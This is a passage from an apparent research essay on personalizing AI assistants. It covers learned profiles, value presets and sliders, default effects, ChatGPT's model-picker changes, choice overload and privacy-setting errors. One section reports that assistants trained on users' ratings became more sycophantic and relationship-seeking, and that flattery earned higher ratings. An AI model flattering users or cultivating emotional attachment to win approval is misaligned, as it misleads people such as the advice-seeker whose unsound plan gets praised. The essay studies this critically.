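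*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Participants compared pairs of answers and preferred the personalized one 62% of the time. However, the other answer came from a non-personalized baseline, and the personalized assistant seems to have learned from a simulated population as well as from the individual. The 62% is therefore more comparable to the 59% that PRISM-X implies for the individual model against the generic one than to the 53% it implies for the individual model against the pooled one.

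People's inconsistency also limits what any profile can achieve. In PRISM-X, participants' highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one in only 68.8% of rounds, even though they gave the two judgements minutes apart. GPT-4o did much worse when it simulated each participant from a profile and read the same conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it favoured whichever model came first in its input. Simulated users did roughly recover the order of the four models, so they can help to compare methods, but they are poor evidence that a method suits particular people. Researchers often test personalization methods only on simulated users, which makes PRISM-X unusual.

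### Why written profiles did badly

Of the four models, the prompted one is closest to what companies sell because, like ChatGPT's memory, it relies on written notes about the user. In PRISM-X, such notes made the answers less popular than those of a model with no information about the user.

Some participants' notes contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. Others also included a summary that GPT-4o wrote from the person's stated wishes, conversations and ratings. The average rating was 52 with demographics alone, 59 with the summaries and 65 with the individual model. The individual model also needed only ten units of input per person, compared with 175 for the demographic notes and 581 for the summaries.

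Much of the penalty came from answer length. The prompted model's first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two fine-tuned models. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick an answer by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the prompted model was no longer reliably worse than the generic one in people's choices and rankings. The pooled model's advantage also shrank considerably, while the individual model kept a significant advantage on all three main measures. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that individual training captured more than a preference for longer answers.

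The prompted models were also small, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues did not try to optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with the most capable models. A small model may use a description of its user clumsily, for instance by dwelling on her age when she has asked about something else. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of crude profiles, but it is little evidence of how well memory works in ChatGPT or Claude in December 2026.

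### What the ratings rewarded

Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as a friend and encouraging an emotional connection). They also scored 0.46 higher on specificity, which is more clearly an improvement.

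Among answers of the same length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for each point of relationship-seeking. If these associations were causal, the added sycophancy would account for roughly 1.1 points of the fine-tuned models' advantage, nearly as much as the whole benefit of training on each person's own ratings.

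Kirk and colleagues measured the rise in sycophancy across the pooled and individual models together, so it is not specific to individual training. A company that trained three presets on users' ratings could expect the same problem in all of them. But flattery makes it harder to judge personalization by how much people like it. The woman who is thinking of resigning might give her highest rating to an assistant that praises her business plan, whether or not the plan is sound.

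Sessions averaging 52 minutes can't show whether a user would still be glad of the advice a year later. Longer trials can mislead without a comparison group. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that several changes during a five-day trial came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization.

### The methods people find acceptable

At the end of PRISM-X, participants rated six ways an assistant could learn about them on how useful each would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. Active methods averaged 74.2 out of 100, and passive ones averaged 52.5.

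The gap of almost 22 points overstates the objection to memory, because the passive group includes some unusually intrusive methods. Typed instructions scored about 76 and ratings of answers about 73. Among the passive methods, full chat history scored about 64, demographics 61, psychological characteristics 50, and physical reactions recorded by a camera 36. Most users of today's assistants choose between typed instructions and chat history, which scored about 12 points apart. People thought chat history would be nearly as useful as instructions, but they rated it about 15 points lower for control and 14 points lower for comfort.

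The survey had no questions about presets. People might accept them about as readily as typed instructions, since both depend on a deliberate choice. The questions about how an assistant learns also did not separate style from values. A person could be happy for an assistant to infer that she likes short answers but object to it inferring her politics.

Participants' wishes were fairly stable. In 2023 they wrote a short description of how an AI should behave, and two years later 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. When invited to revise it, 47% changed it, usually only slightly. This stability supports using a standing preset or profile, at least for the general wishes that people put into words.

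### Sorting people into a few groups

A menu of presets can work well if most people fall into a few groups, even if individual differences are real. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, using judgements that involve values, such as whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. They did not test presets for an assistant, but their method solves nearly the same problem as designing a menu.

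A language model uses some of a person's ratings to write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model learns to predict a person's other ratings from a profile. To form groups, the researchers take 100 of these profiles as candidates and calculate how well each one predicts each person's known ratings. They then search for the two, four or eight candidates that give the best predictions when each person is assigned the one that best predicts their known ratings. The search replaces one profile at a time with the best available alternative and stops when no replacement improves the predictions. This resembles the earlier procedure for improving a menu, except that every item must be a description people can read.

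Sorensen and colleagues measured success by usable information, meaning how much a model's prediction error falls when it is given information about a person. For comparison, they gave the model the person's example ratings directly. Sorting people into two groups kept 60% of the information in those examples in DICES, a dataset of judgements about toxic chatbot conversations, and 51% in OpinionQA, a survey of American political and social opinions. With eight groups, predictions in both datasets were about as good as when each person had their own profile.

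Grouping worked less well on a dataset of hate-speech judgements and on ValuePrism, a collection of moral judgements, although it still kept at least 20% of the information. ValuePrism is weak evidence about users because Sorensen and colleagues treated each of its values, rights and duties as a separate rater, so the result shows, unsurprisingly, that thousands of moral considerations do not fit well into eight groups. The hate-speech data are more relevant because the 864 raters were people.

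The successful cases seem to be those where one main difference between people affects many of their judgements. In OpinionQA, one of the two groups was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative, although the method had no access to people's politics. In DICES, the main difference was general sensitivity to offensive language, and the groups cut across nationality, age and other demographic categories. The hate-speech profiles, by contrast, cover several separate issues, including profanity, stereotyping and strongly worded opinions. A single scale from tolerant to sensitive poorly describes someone who tolerates swearing but objects to stereotypes.

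This fits the theory that small menus work well when traits vary together. Sorensen and colleagues caution that they cannot fully tell whether the population is hard to group or their method failed to find the right groups. It is also easier to score predictions of people's judgements than the quality of advice given to them. Two people may agree that a message is toxic and still want different help in answering it.

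### The case for finer value settings

The strongest evidence for adapting an assistant to detailed personal values comes from *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026). The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which includes security, achievement, tradition and care for others. A national sample of 959 Americans answered a 57-item questionnaire that measured how important each value was to them, relative to their own average. The researchers then chose 152 of the resulting profiles that differed from one another as much as possible.

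The system uses at most four of the 19 values for each question. A language model first scores each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this score by the value's importance to the user and selects the two values with the highest products. It also selects up to two relevant values that matter less to the user than average, and instructs the assistant to give them less weight.

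Suppose the woman with the business plan scores +1.4 for care for others, +1.2 for choosing her own course, +0.9 for security and −0.6 for achievement. Her question about resigning might get a relevance score of 0 for care for others and 1 for the rest. The assistant would then weigh her independence against her security and put less emphasis on achievement. It would leave out care for others, her most important value, because her question doesn't involve it.

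Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the system on requests for advice in which two values conflict. Another language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the order of these scores and the order in the user's profile. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for the generic model, again Llama 3.1 8B, was 0.13, and telling it the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics made no difference. Giving it the full profile raised the correlation to 0.29, and giving it only the selected values raised it to 0.37. The best version, which also used small add-ons trained to express particular values, reached 0.52.

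Selecting the relevant values therefore worked better than supplying all of them. This counts against fine-grained personalization that gives the assistant everything known about the user, but it supports personalization that selects the values relevant to each question. A preset that always favours security could not do this, because it would emphasize security even when the user asked how to divide the housework. Such selection may be needed fairly often, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of the personal advice requests in a sample from real chats.

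The correlation measures how closely the advice matches a questionnaire, not whether users approve of it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose this measure because people asked whether an answer reflects their values may be swayed by its other qualities. But it doesn't show whether anyone would prefer the matched advice or be better off with it. Someone who cares a lot about status may want an adviser who shares that priority, or one who questions it.

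Human readers also saw a much smaller change than the correlations might suggest. Fifty-one people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Selecting values in the prompt raised the ratings for those values by only 0.19 points, from 4.44 to 4.62 after rounding. This check did not include the trained add-ons, which might have a more visible effect. With the best version of the add-ons, the automated judge's score for logical quality fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5, although human readers saw a smaller drop, from 4.1 to 3.9.

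The system would also work less well for some users than others, since it was worst at expressing values such as power, achievement and wealth. This may be because the model's original training favours caution and concern for others. The researchers picked unusually varied profiles and did not test a short menu of presets, so we cannot tell from the results how much a typical user would gain over a well-chosen value preset.

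### Sliders, calibration and silent learning

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for users to control steering, a method that adjusts a model's activations. In the first, users set the strength with a slider that ran from −100 to 100. In the second, a calibration step, they compared pairs of answers two or three times, and the system set the strength accordingly. In the third, the system inferred the strength from users' reactions, so a complaint that a gift was too expensive shifted the chatbot towards cheaper suggestions. The baseline was an ordinary chatbot that users could personalize only by typing.

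Fourteen people used all four designs to choose gifts, holidays, restaurants and recipes. The controls changed what the assistant recommended, such as luxury or budget gifts, so this report treats them as value settings, although they concern everyday tastes. Six people gave their highest rating for likely future use to the slider, five to silent learning, three to calibration and none to the baseline. But satisfaction and perceived control did not differ significantly between the baseline and any other design.

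With 14 participants, a test like this would usually detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. A split of 6, 5 and 3 is also about what chance would produce if people had no general favourite. The interviews are more informative because they show why people disagreed. Those who liked the slider wanted control, while those who liked silent learning wanted to talk normally and let the system adjust. One participant said the displayed estimate of their tastes "felt judgy", and others wanted to correct what the system had learned.

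Answers matched people's stated tastes most closely with calibration (a correlation of 0.59), followed by the slider (0.46), silent learning (0.26) and the baseline (0.11). But calibration misjudged one participant badly, settling on a strong preference for budget gifts when that person then kept asking for luxury ones. Bo and colleagues note that their model was small, their baseline weak and their tasks low-stakes, so the ranking may not hold for a better chatbot or for advice about quitting a job.

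In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people eight sliders for a chatbot's personality, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. The sliders mainly control style, although subservience also affects how far the assistant defers to the user. Each slider had five levels, giving 390,625 possible combinations. Participants set all eight before each of three conversations and could then change one slider after every exchange.

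Participants ended up using a small part of that range. A clustering method sorted their final settings into three groups for a conversation about stress at work, two for one about a nightmare and five for one about leading a team. In the stress conversation, the two largest groups contained 85% of participants. People within a group still differed, and 60 participants are too few to establish the exact number of groups. But the pattern suggests that a few presets could cover much of what people chose, if people could switch presets for different tasks.

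Many of the finer adjustments may also have been wasted, since 15 participants said moving the sliders had little effect. Another said it was hard to imagine what all the settings would do together. Seven asked for presets, such as a "wise old man" or a business coach, though the researchers had shown everyone three named examples beforehand, including a "Blunt Expert", which may have suggested the idea. The seven wanted to adjust the presets afterwards, so they were asking for an easier way to start using the sliders, not a replacement for them.

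## Defaults and the number of options

The people in these experiments adjusted their chatbots because researchers asked them to. Nobody asks this of someone who opens an assistant to get help with a letter, and research on defaults suggests that she will often keep the behaviour she starts with. The calculations in favour of small menus, however, assumed that every user picks the preset that suits them best.

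### Why people keep the default

Organ donation is the best-known example. A form can ask people to tick a box if they want to be donors, or to tick it if they don't. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, note that sign-up rates are in the high nineties in countries that register everyone who doesn't object, and far lower in countries that wait for people to volunteer. Countries differ in many other ways, but experiments show the same pattern. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes one in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Nearly half of the people who would have said yes to a direct question therefore seem not to have signed up when they had to opt in.

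Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons why defaults influence choices. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, which is why defaults have less influence on people who distrust the designer. Finally, people treat the default as something they already have, so they judge each alternative by what they would gain and lose by switching, and losses tend to weigh more than equal gains.

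All three could apply to the woman who is thinking of resigning. To get bolder or more cautious advice than the default, she would have to find the settings, doubt that the company had already chosen sensibly, and give up a manner she is used to. Telling her about the default might not change much. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarizes research on nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that influence people without removing any option. It reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but does not change when the nudge is disclosed.

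### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. Opt-out defaults raised the uptake of the preselected option by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, this meant that 27 more people in every 100 ended up with that option.

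The effects varied widely around the average. Defaults significantly increased uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in 10, and significantly reduced uptake in 2. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones, perhaps because people hold their preferences about products less firmly. If so, more people should keep the default for a style setting, such as warmth, than for a value setting that touches their religion or politics. This is a guess, since none of the comparisons involved an AI assistant.

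To explain the spread, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three reasons. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. Changing a personality setting several taps deep in a menu takes an amount of effort somewhere between the two. The studies also showed people the choice, whereas many users may never see an assistant's settings, so even more of them could keep the default.

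Researchers seriously disagree about whether published studies exaggerate effects of this kind. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined about 450 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had an effect of 0.62. But small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a pattern that appears when researchers publish successes and leave failures unpublished. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged this bias and judged it moderate.

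Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged the publication bias severe. They averaged the estimates from several statistical models of how results might go missing, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better, and the average effect of nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

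This weakens the evidence for defaults, though less than for most nudges. Maier and colleagues did not give a separate figure for defaults, but grouped them with other changes to the structure of a choice, such as the effort it takes or the range of options. The average effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. For a choice that splits people about evenly, the two lower figures correspond to roughly 6 and 11 extra people in every 100. Both intervals begin at zero and extend above 0.4, so the data are compatible with no average effect and with a fairly large one. For nudges that only provide information, by contrast, they found strong evidence against any average effect.

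Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but they rely on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so their view is not independent confirmation of it. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for missing studies themselves and concluded that, if anything, large effects were underreported. They warned that these checks are unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did.

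The corrections have critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of published estimates are positive, and that the corrected averages come out near zero only because the models assume a symmetrical bell curve of true effects. To complete the curve, the models infer many negative results that nobody published. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. Even in the models that produced near-zero averages, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

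*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) reports that an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses found no reliable way to tell which nudges work, partly because most of the meta-analyses were of poor quality. The case for defaults is stronger than for most nudges, since there are plausible reasons for them to work and some of their effects outside the laboratory have been very large. *The Limits of Defaults* cites a company retirement plan that 86% of new employees joined when enrolment was the default and 50% when it wasn't. Many users will probably stay with an assistant's default even though they would have been happier with something else, but 27 in 100 is not a safe forecast for any particular setting.

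### How many people change an assistant's settings

No good public figure exists for the share of people who ever change an assistant's personality or write custom instructions. The nearest is OpenAI's statement that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. If the six other alternatives to the default style had been equally popular, people who had picked a style would have received 17.5% of responses. But there is no evidence that they were, and counting responses gives extra weight to people who chat a lot.

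OpenAI (2026) reported in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, an older model, each day. Most of those counted in the total couldn't have selected it, because OpenAI had replaced it as the default months earlier and had brought it back only for paying customers. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of people who use settings.

The best evidence comes from ChatGPT's model picker, the list from which users select a model. Model choice differs from style and value settings because it mainly affects how much work goes into an answer, but it is still a useful test of whether people will change a setting when they have something to gain.

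### The removal and return of ChatGPT's model picker

Before August 2025, ChatGPT's model picker offered several models, such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That month OpenAI released GPT-5, which its *Model Release Notes* describe as simplifying ChatGPT to "a single auto-switching system". According to Fortune (2025), a router switched to deeper reasoning when a question needed it. Paying users could still select GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking, but the older models disappeared from the picker.

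Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published usage figures, which Willison (2025) quotes. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers who did so had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison remarks on how few people had used the old picker to move up from GPT-4o.

Automatic choice accounts for only part of the rise. Some people were probably trying out a new model, and Plus subscribers could still select the reasoning version themselves. The figures also don't show whether the extra reasoning improved the answers. But a sevenfold rise among free users within days is hard to explain unless most of them had been using whatever model ChatGPT gave them.

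People who had been choosing their model objected loudly, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred the old one's warmth. OpenAI also reintroduced a manual choice, this time between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quotes Altman's prediction that "most users will want Auto", with the other two modes there for some people. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* describes a setting that also brought back GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The original change was meant to simplify the picker, but users ended up with three modes and a separate list of old models.

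In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic model routing for everyone on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. In a notice copied by Devicebase, OpenAI said that free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default "to maximize choice" and could still select Thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* notes that Instant was the fastest and cheapest model in the series and that the change affected hundreds of millions of people. If free users went back to their habits of early 2025, fewer than one in a hundred would select Thinking on a given day. The default would then determine which model nearly all of them used, even though OpenAI had given them more control.

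OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people, and many of them liked GPT-4o for its style. A setting that only a small share of users choose can therefore matter a great deal to them.

By August 2026 OpenAI had changed the controls again. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers received a slider for how much thought goes into each answer, while free users received a Think button. The slider is effectively a trait setting and the button is close to a menu of two presets, but both still require the user to act.

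### What happens to people who never choose

In the one-trait model from earlier, three presets remove 89% of the loss if everyone picks one. If only one person in ten picks a preset and the other nine keep a default in the middle of the scale, the presets remove about 9%. That rises to about 25% if the people who choose are the tenth of users with the most extreme ideals, whom the default serves worst.

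A learned profile doesn't depend on anyone opening a menu, so even rough estimates could work better than a menu does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the profile's typical error would only have to be below about 0.25, which is not much lower than the 0.29 for a single default. This is a better argument for learned profiles than the small gain in ratings that PRISM-X found. However, the calculation assumes that errors do no harm until they add up. For a value setting, one confident mistake about how much risk a person accepts could be worse than a bland default.

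For people who never choose, the comparison is between a default that is the same for everyone and a profile that changes without their input. Many already have both. Someone on an individual plan who has never opened Claude's settings gets the standard behaviour, adjusted by whatever the memory system has recorded about her. She may leave the profile on for the usual reasons people keep defaults, because it is easier or because she assumes that Anthropic recommends it.

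A default is the same for all users, but it can change over time. OpenAI's release notes record at least five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday model between January and May 2026. One made its default personality more conversational, and another reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". OpenAI also lowered the standard thinking time in January because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update accidentally lowered the Extended setting, so people who had selected it for more thorough work got less thinking time than they had chosen until OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later.

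When a company changes a default, millions of people get the new behaviour at about the same time and can compare what they notice. A change to a profile affects only one person. If the woman's assistant gradually becomes more encouraging about her business plan, she has no one with the same change to compare notes with, and she may reasonably think that her plan has improved.

### Choice overload

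A longer menu might also discourage the people who do open it. Choice overload means that people who face too many options become less likely to choose any of them, or less satisfied with what they choose. In the classic demonstration, Iyengar and Lepper (2000, *When Choice Is Demotivating*) set up a tasting table in a Californian supermarket with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers, compared with 40% for the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller. Of everyone who walked past, about 12% bought jam from the small display and fewer than 2% from the large one.

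Many later experiments did not find the same thing. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 experiments and found that the average effect of having more options was almost exactly zero. As with nudges, the effect varied a lot between experiments. In some, a larger selection put people off, and in others they preferred it or were more likely to buy.

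*Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 results from about 7,200 participants to identify when having more options causes overload. A larger selection was more likely to cause overload when the options were hard to compare, the task of choosing was itself difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they were trying to decide with as little effort as possible. Overload was a real effect once the analysis accounted for these conditions.

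Behaviour settings seem to meet all four conditions. Options are easiest to compare when they differ in the same respect, such as size. Quirky, Efficient and Cynical vary in different respects, and none is clearly better than the others. A person who wants both jokes and short answers has to decide which she would rather give up. Value presets would be even harder to compare, because a preset that weighs financial risk differently may give the same answers as another for weeks, until someone asks about money.

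Choosing a preset is also difficult because a user has to predict how it will behave in conversations she hasn't had yet, whereas a shopper can taste a jam in a few seconds. Sample answers would help her judge style, which is visible in almost any reply, but they would help less with values unless they covered the hard cases.

People are more likely to know what they want from an assistant in general terms than in detail. Participants in PRISM-X mostly stood by the descriptions they had given two years earlier of how an AI should behave, so people don't simply make up their preferences about assistants when asked. But someone can be sure that she wants honesty and have no idea whether she wants a risk setting of 6 or 7. The woman who is thinking of resigning may never have rated her tolerance for risk, and she may be asking for advice because she doesn't know how much risk she is prepared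 to take.

Most people open an assistant to get something done, and choosing settings is extra work before they can start. Others enjoy adjusting an assistant's personality. Chernev and colleagues found less overload among people who were browsing than among people who had to make a choice, so a long menu may be pleasant for enthusiasts but tiresome for everyone else.

This evidence doesn't show that today's menus are too long. ChatGPT's seven base styles are closer in number to the small jam display than to the large one, and each characteristic has only three levels. The more likely problem is that people cannot tell what each option does, and cutting seven presets to four would not fix that.

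Overload would also be harder to detect in an assistant than in a shop. A shopper who gives up on choosing a jam leaves without one, which the shop can count as a lost sale, while a user who gives up on a settings menu keeps the default and continues chatting. If few people change their settings, the company cannot tell from this alone whether they are content, confused or unaware that the settings exist.

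### How a short menu steers people

A short menu avoids some of these difficulties, but how often people choose an option still depends on which others are offered. In an experiment reported in *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992), people who could choose between a basic camera and a better, more expensive one split evenly. Another group could also choose a third camera, which was better still and cost about twice as much as the second. In that group, 22% chose the basic camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. This is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others.

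Suppose a company offers two presets for advice on big decisions, Thorough and Brisk. Thorough answers mention nine of every ten serious risks and take four minutes to read. Brisk answers mention five of every ten and take two minutes. The company then adds Headline, whose answers mention two of every ten and take thirty seconds. The table shows what would happen if users split in the same proportions as the camera buyers.

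| Preset | Risks mentioned | Reading time | Share with two presets | Share with three presets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9 in 10 | 4 minutes | 50% | 22% |
| Brisk | 5 in 10 | 2 minutes | 50% | 57% |
| Headline | 2 in 10 | 30 seconds | – | 21% |

If people had settled preferences, adding Headline could draw users away from Brisk and Thorough but could not make either more popular. Instead, Brisk gains users and Thorough loses more than half of its users. The average user would then hear about roughly five risks in ten instead of seven. These presets are value settings because they change which considerations reach the user. The company would have caused this shift without removing or altering either existing preset, and it might prefer the result, since shorter answers cost less to generate.

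A different third preset could push people the same way. Suppose the company adds Relaxed instead of Headline. Relaxed mentions five risks in ten, as Brisk does, but takes three minutes to read. Hardly anyone should want it, because Brisk covers the same risks in less time. Relaxed isn't clearly worse than Thorough, however, because its answers are shorter. Adding it therefore gives people a simple reason to pick Brisk, which is now clearly better than one of the other presets. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) demonstrated this decoy effect using products such as beer and restaurants.

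The decoy effect is the more fragile of the two. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it appeared when numbers described every feature of the options but mostly disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Companies describe presets in words and rarely in numbers, so a decoy might have little effect on a real menu. The shares in the table are for cameras and may not apply to advice either.

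The compromise effect can occur whenever people recognize an order among the options. "Cautious, balanced, bold" has an obvious middle option, unlike "Quirky, Efficient, Cynical", so a menu of values arranged along a scale is more prone to the effect than most current style menus. Balanced was both the middle option and the default on the old Bing Chat menu. Users who stayed on it may have liked it best, but they also had other reasons to stay, such as its position and its being the default.

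Finer controls have the same problem. People who are unsure what they want will judge their position on a slider by its ends. If the woman sets her risk slider to 7 out of 10, she probably means "bolder than most, but not reckless". If the designers later stretched the scale so that 10 meant more reckless advice, the same 7 would give her riskier advice.

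## What privacy settings show about detailed control

A person who sets an AI assistant's risk slider to 7 may not get the advice she had in mind. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but there is much more on similar mismatches in privacy settings. Social networks have offered detailed privacy settings since the 2000s, and researchers can compare each setting with what its owner says she wants. These settings control who can see or use a person's data, not style or values. But as with value settings, people may not discover a mistake until it matters.

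### Facebook settings and what their owners wanted

Liu, Gummadi and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings*, asked 200 American users who should ideally be able to see each of up to ten of their photos. Their software then read the actual settings, which had five levels from "only me" to "everyone", the default. For 907 photos chosen at random, the setting matched the owner's wish 37% of the time. Shuffling the same settings among the photos would have matched about 28% of the time, so people's choices did only a little better than chance.

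The default caused many of these errors. Everyone on Facebook could see 46% of the photos, but the owners wanted this for only 20%. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked at 768 photos whose owners had changed the default, and found that the setting matched the owner's wishes for just 39%. This slightly understates the owners' success. The default was visibility to everyone, so the 131 photos in this group that owners now wanted everyone to see had to count as errors. Without them, the rate is still only about 46%.

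More photos would have had the right audience if Facebook had shown every photo to all of the owner's friends and removed the detailed controls. Owners wanted "all friends" for 51% of the random photos and 54% of those with changed settings. But this comparison treats all errors as equally serious. For 17% of the random photos, owners wanted a smaller audience than all friends, and without controls they could have protected those photos only by taking them down.

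Some of the mismatches arose because the controls were too coarse. Facebook applied one setting to a whole album, but Liu and colleagues asked about individual photos, so an owner who wanted different audiences for two photos in the same album could not have chosen both.

*A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, by Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin, also looked at posts and other text. In late 2010, 65 students at Columbia University said whether they wanted to show or hide 12 topics, such as alcohol, religion and family, from each of four audiences. The researchers' software searched for keywords on these topics and used four test accounts to check who could see the items it found. The students then reviewed the apparent errors. Every student confirmed at least one, and the average was 18. About two thirds of the errors exposed something the student wanted to hide,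 and the rest hid something the student wanted to show.

Every student had at least one error, which isn't very surprising, since each had stated 48 intentions and one misplaced post was enough. It is more worrying that 95% had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. Yet the students planned to leave 76% of the errors unfixed, perhaps because many didn't matter much to them or looked like too much work to fix.

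Madejski and colleagues put much of the blame on how Facebook organized its settings. It sorted them by type of post, such as photos or status updates, while people care about topics. A student who wanted to hide anything about alcohol from strangers had no setting that could do so. Assistants can have the same problem. The woman who is thinking of resigning might want an adviser that is careful with her savings, but none of ChatGPT's characteristics covers that.

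The gap persists despite more than a decade of new privacy tools and publicity. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to collect 18 settings from each of 195 users. Every user was wrong about at least one setting, and users often expected their settings to be more restrictive than they were. The study measured what people believed about their settings rather than what they wanted, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 37%. They do suggest that many people can't correct a setting because they don't know what it is.

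Facebook had also assigned these users an average of 474 advertising topics, far more than most of them expected. These topics are a kind of learned profile, and users seem to have underestimated its size even more than they misjudged their settings. They trusted Facebook less after seeing their real settings, which gives a company some reason not to show people how their settings differ from what they expected.

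### What changes when people get more options

Korff and Böhme (2014), in *Too Much Choice*, tested whether longer lists of privacy options make people unhappy. They asked 112 German-speaking students to enter personal data into what looked like a business networking site and to decide who should see it. Students who were given more checkboxes reported more negative feelings and more regret, and were less satisfied with their choices. The researchers also varied how they grouped sensitive and less sensitive data under each checkbox, but this had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The experiment measured how students felt about their choices, so the longer list may still have produced settings that suited them better.

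A small increase in options may do no harm. Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed 150 students in two countries a cookie dialog, which asks for permission to store data that can track a visitor. Listing three purposes instead of one made no significant difference to what the students chose or how they felt about it. But students who saw a highlighted "select all" button accepted cookies for more purposes, remembered their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. A menu of three presets is probably too short to overload anyone, but its designer could still push people towards one of them with a prominent button.

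Knijnenburg, Kobsa and Jin (2013) studied what happens when an app offers fewer levels of location sharing. According to Knijnenburg's *Privacy in Location-Sharing Social Media*, people who could not find the level they wanted switched to sharing more or less, depending on how close the remaining options seemed to the missing one. Other researchers had argued that people would share less to be safe.

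This supports the assumption in the theory of small menus that people choose the preset nearest to their ideal. It also means that a designer can change what people choose by deleting an option. Suppose an app lets people share their exact position, neighbourhood, city or nothing. If the company removes "city", people who would have picked it may find "neighbourhood" closer to what they wanted than "nothing", and so share more. Similarly, if an assistant's maker removed a "cautious" preset, it could expect many of that preset's users to switch to "balanced".

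The clearest evidence on how people use detailed controls comes from cookie pop-ups. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted pop-ups into their normal browsing. In one of two experiments, the first page of the pop-up had general buttons, either alone or with a list of the purposes the data would be used for, the companies that would receive it, or both. Compared with the buttons alone, the share of people who accepted everything fell by 9 percentage points when the page listed purposes, 20 when it listed companies and 12 when it listed both.

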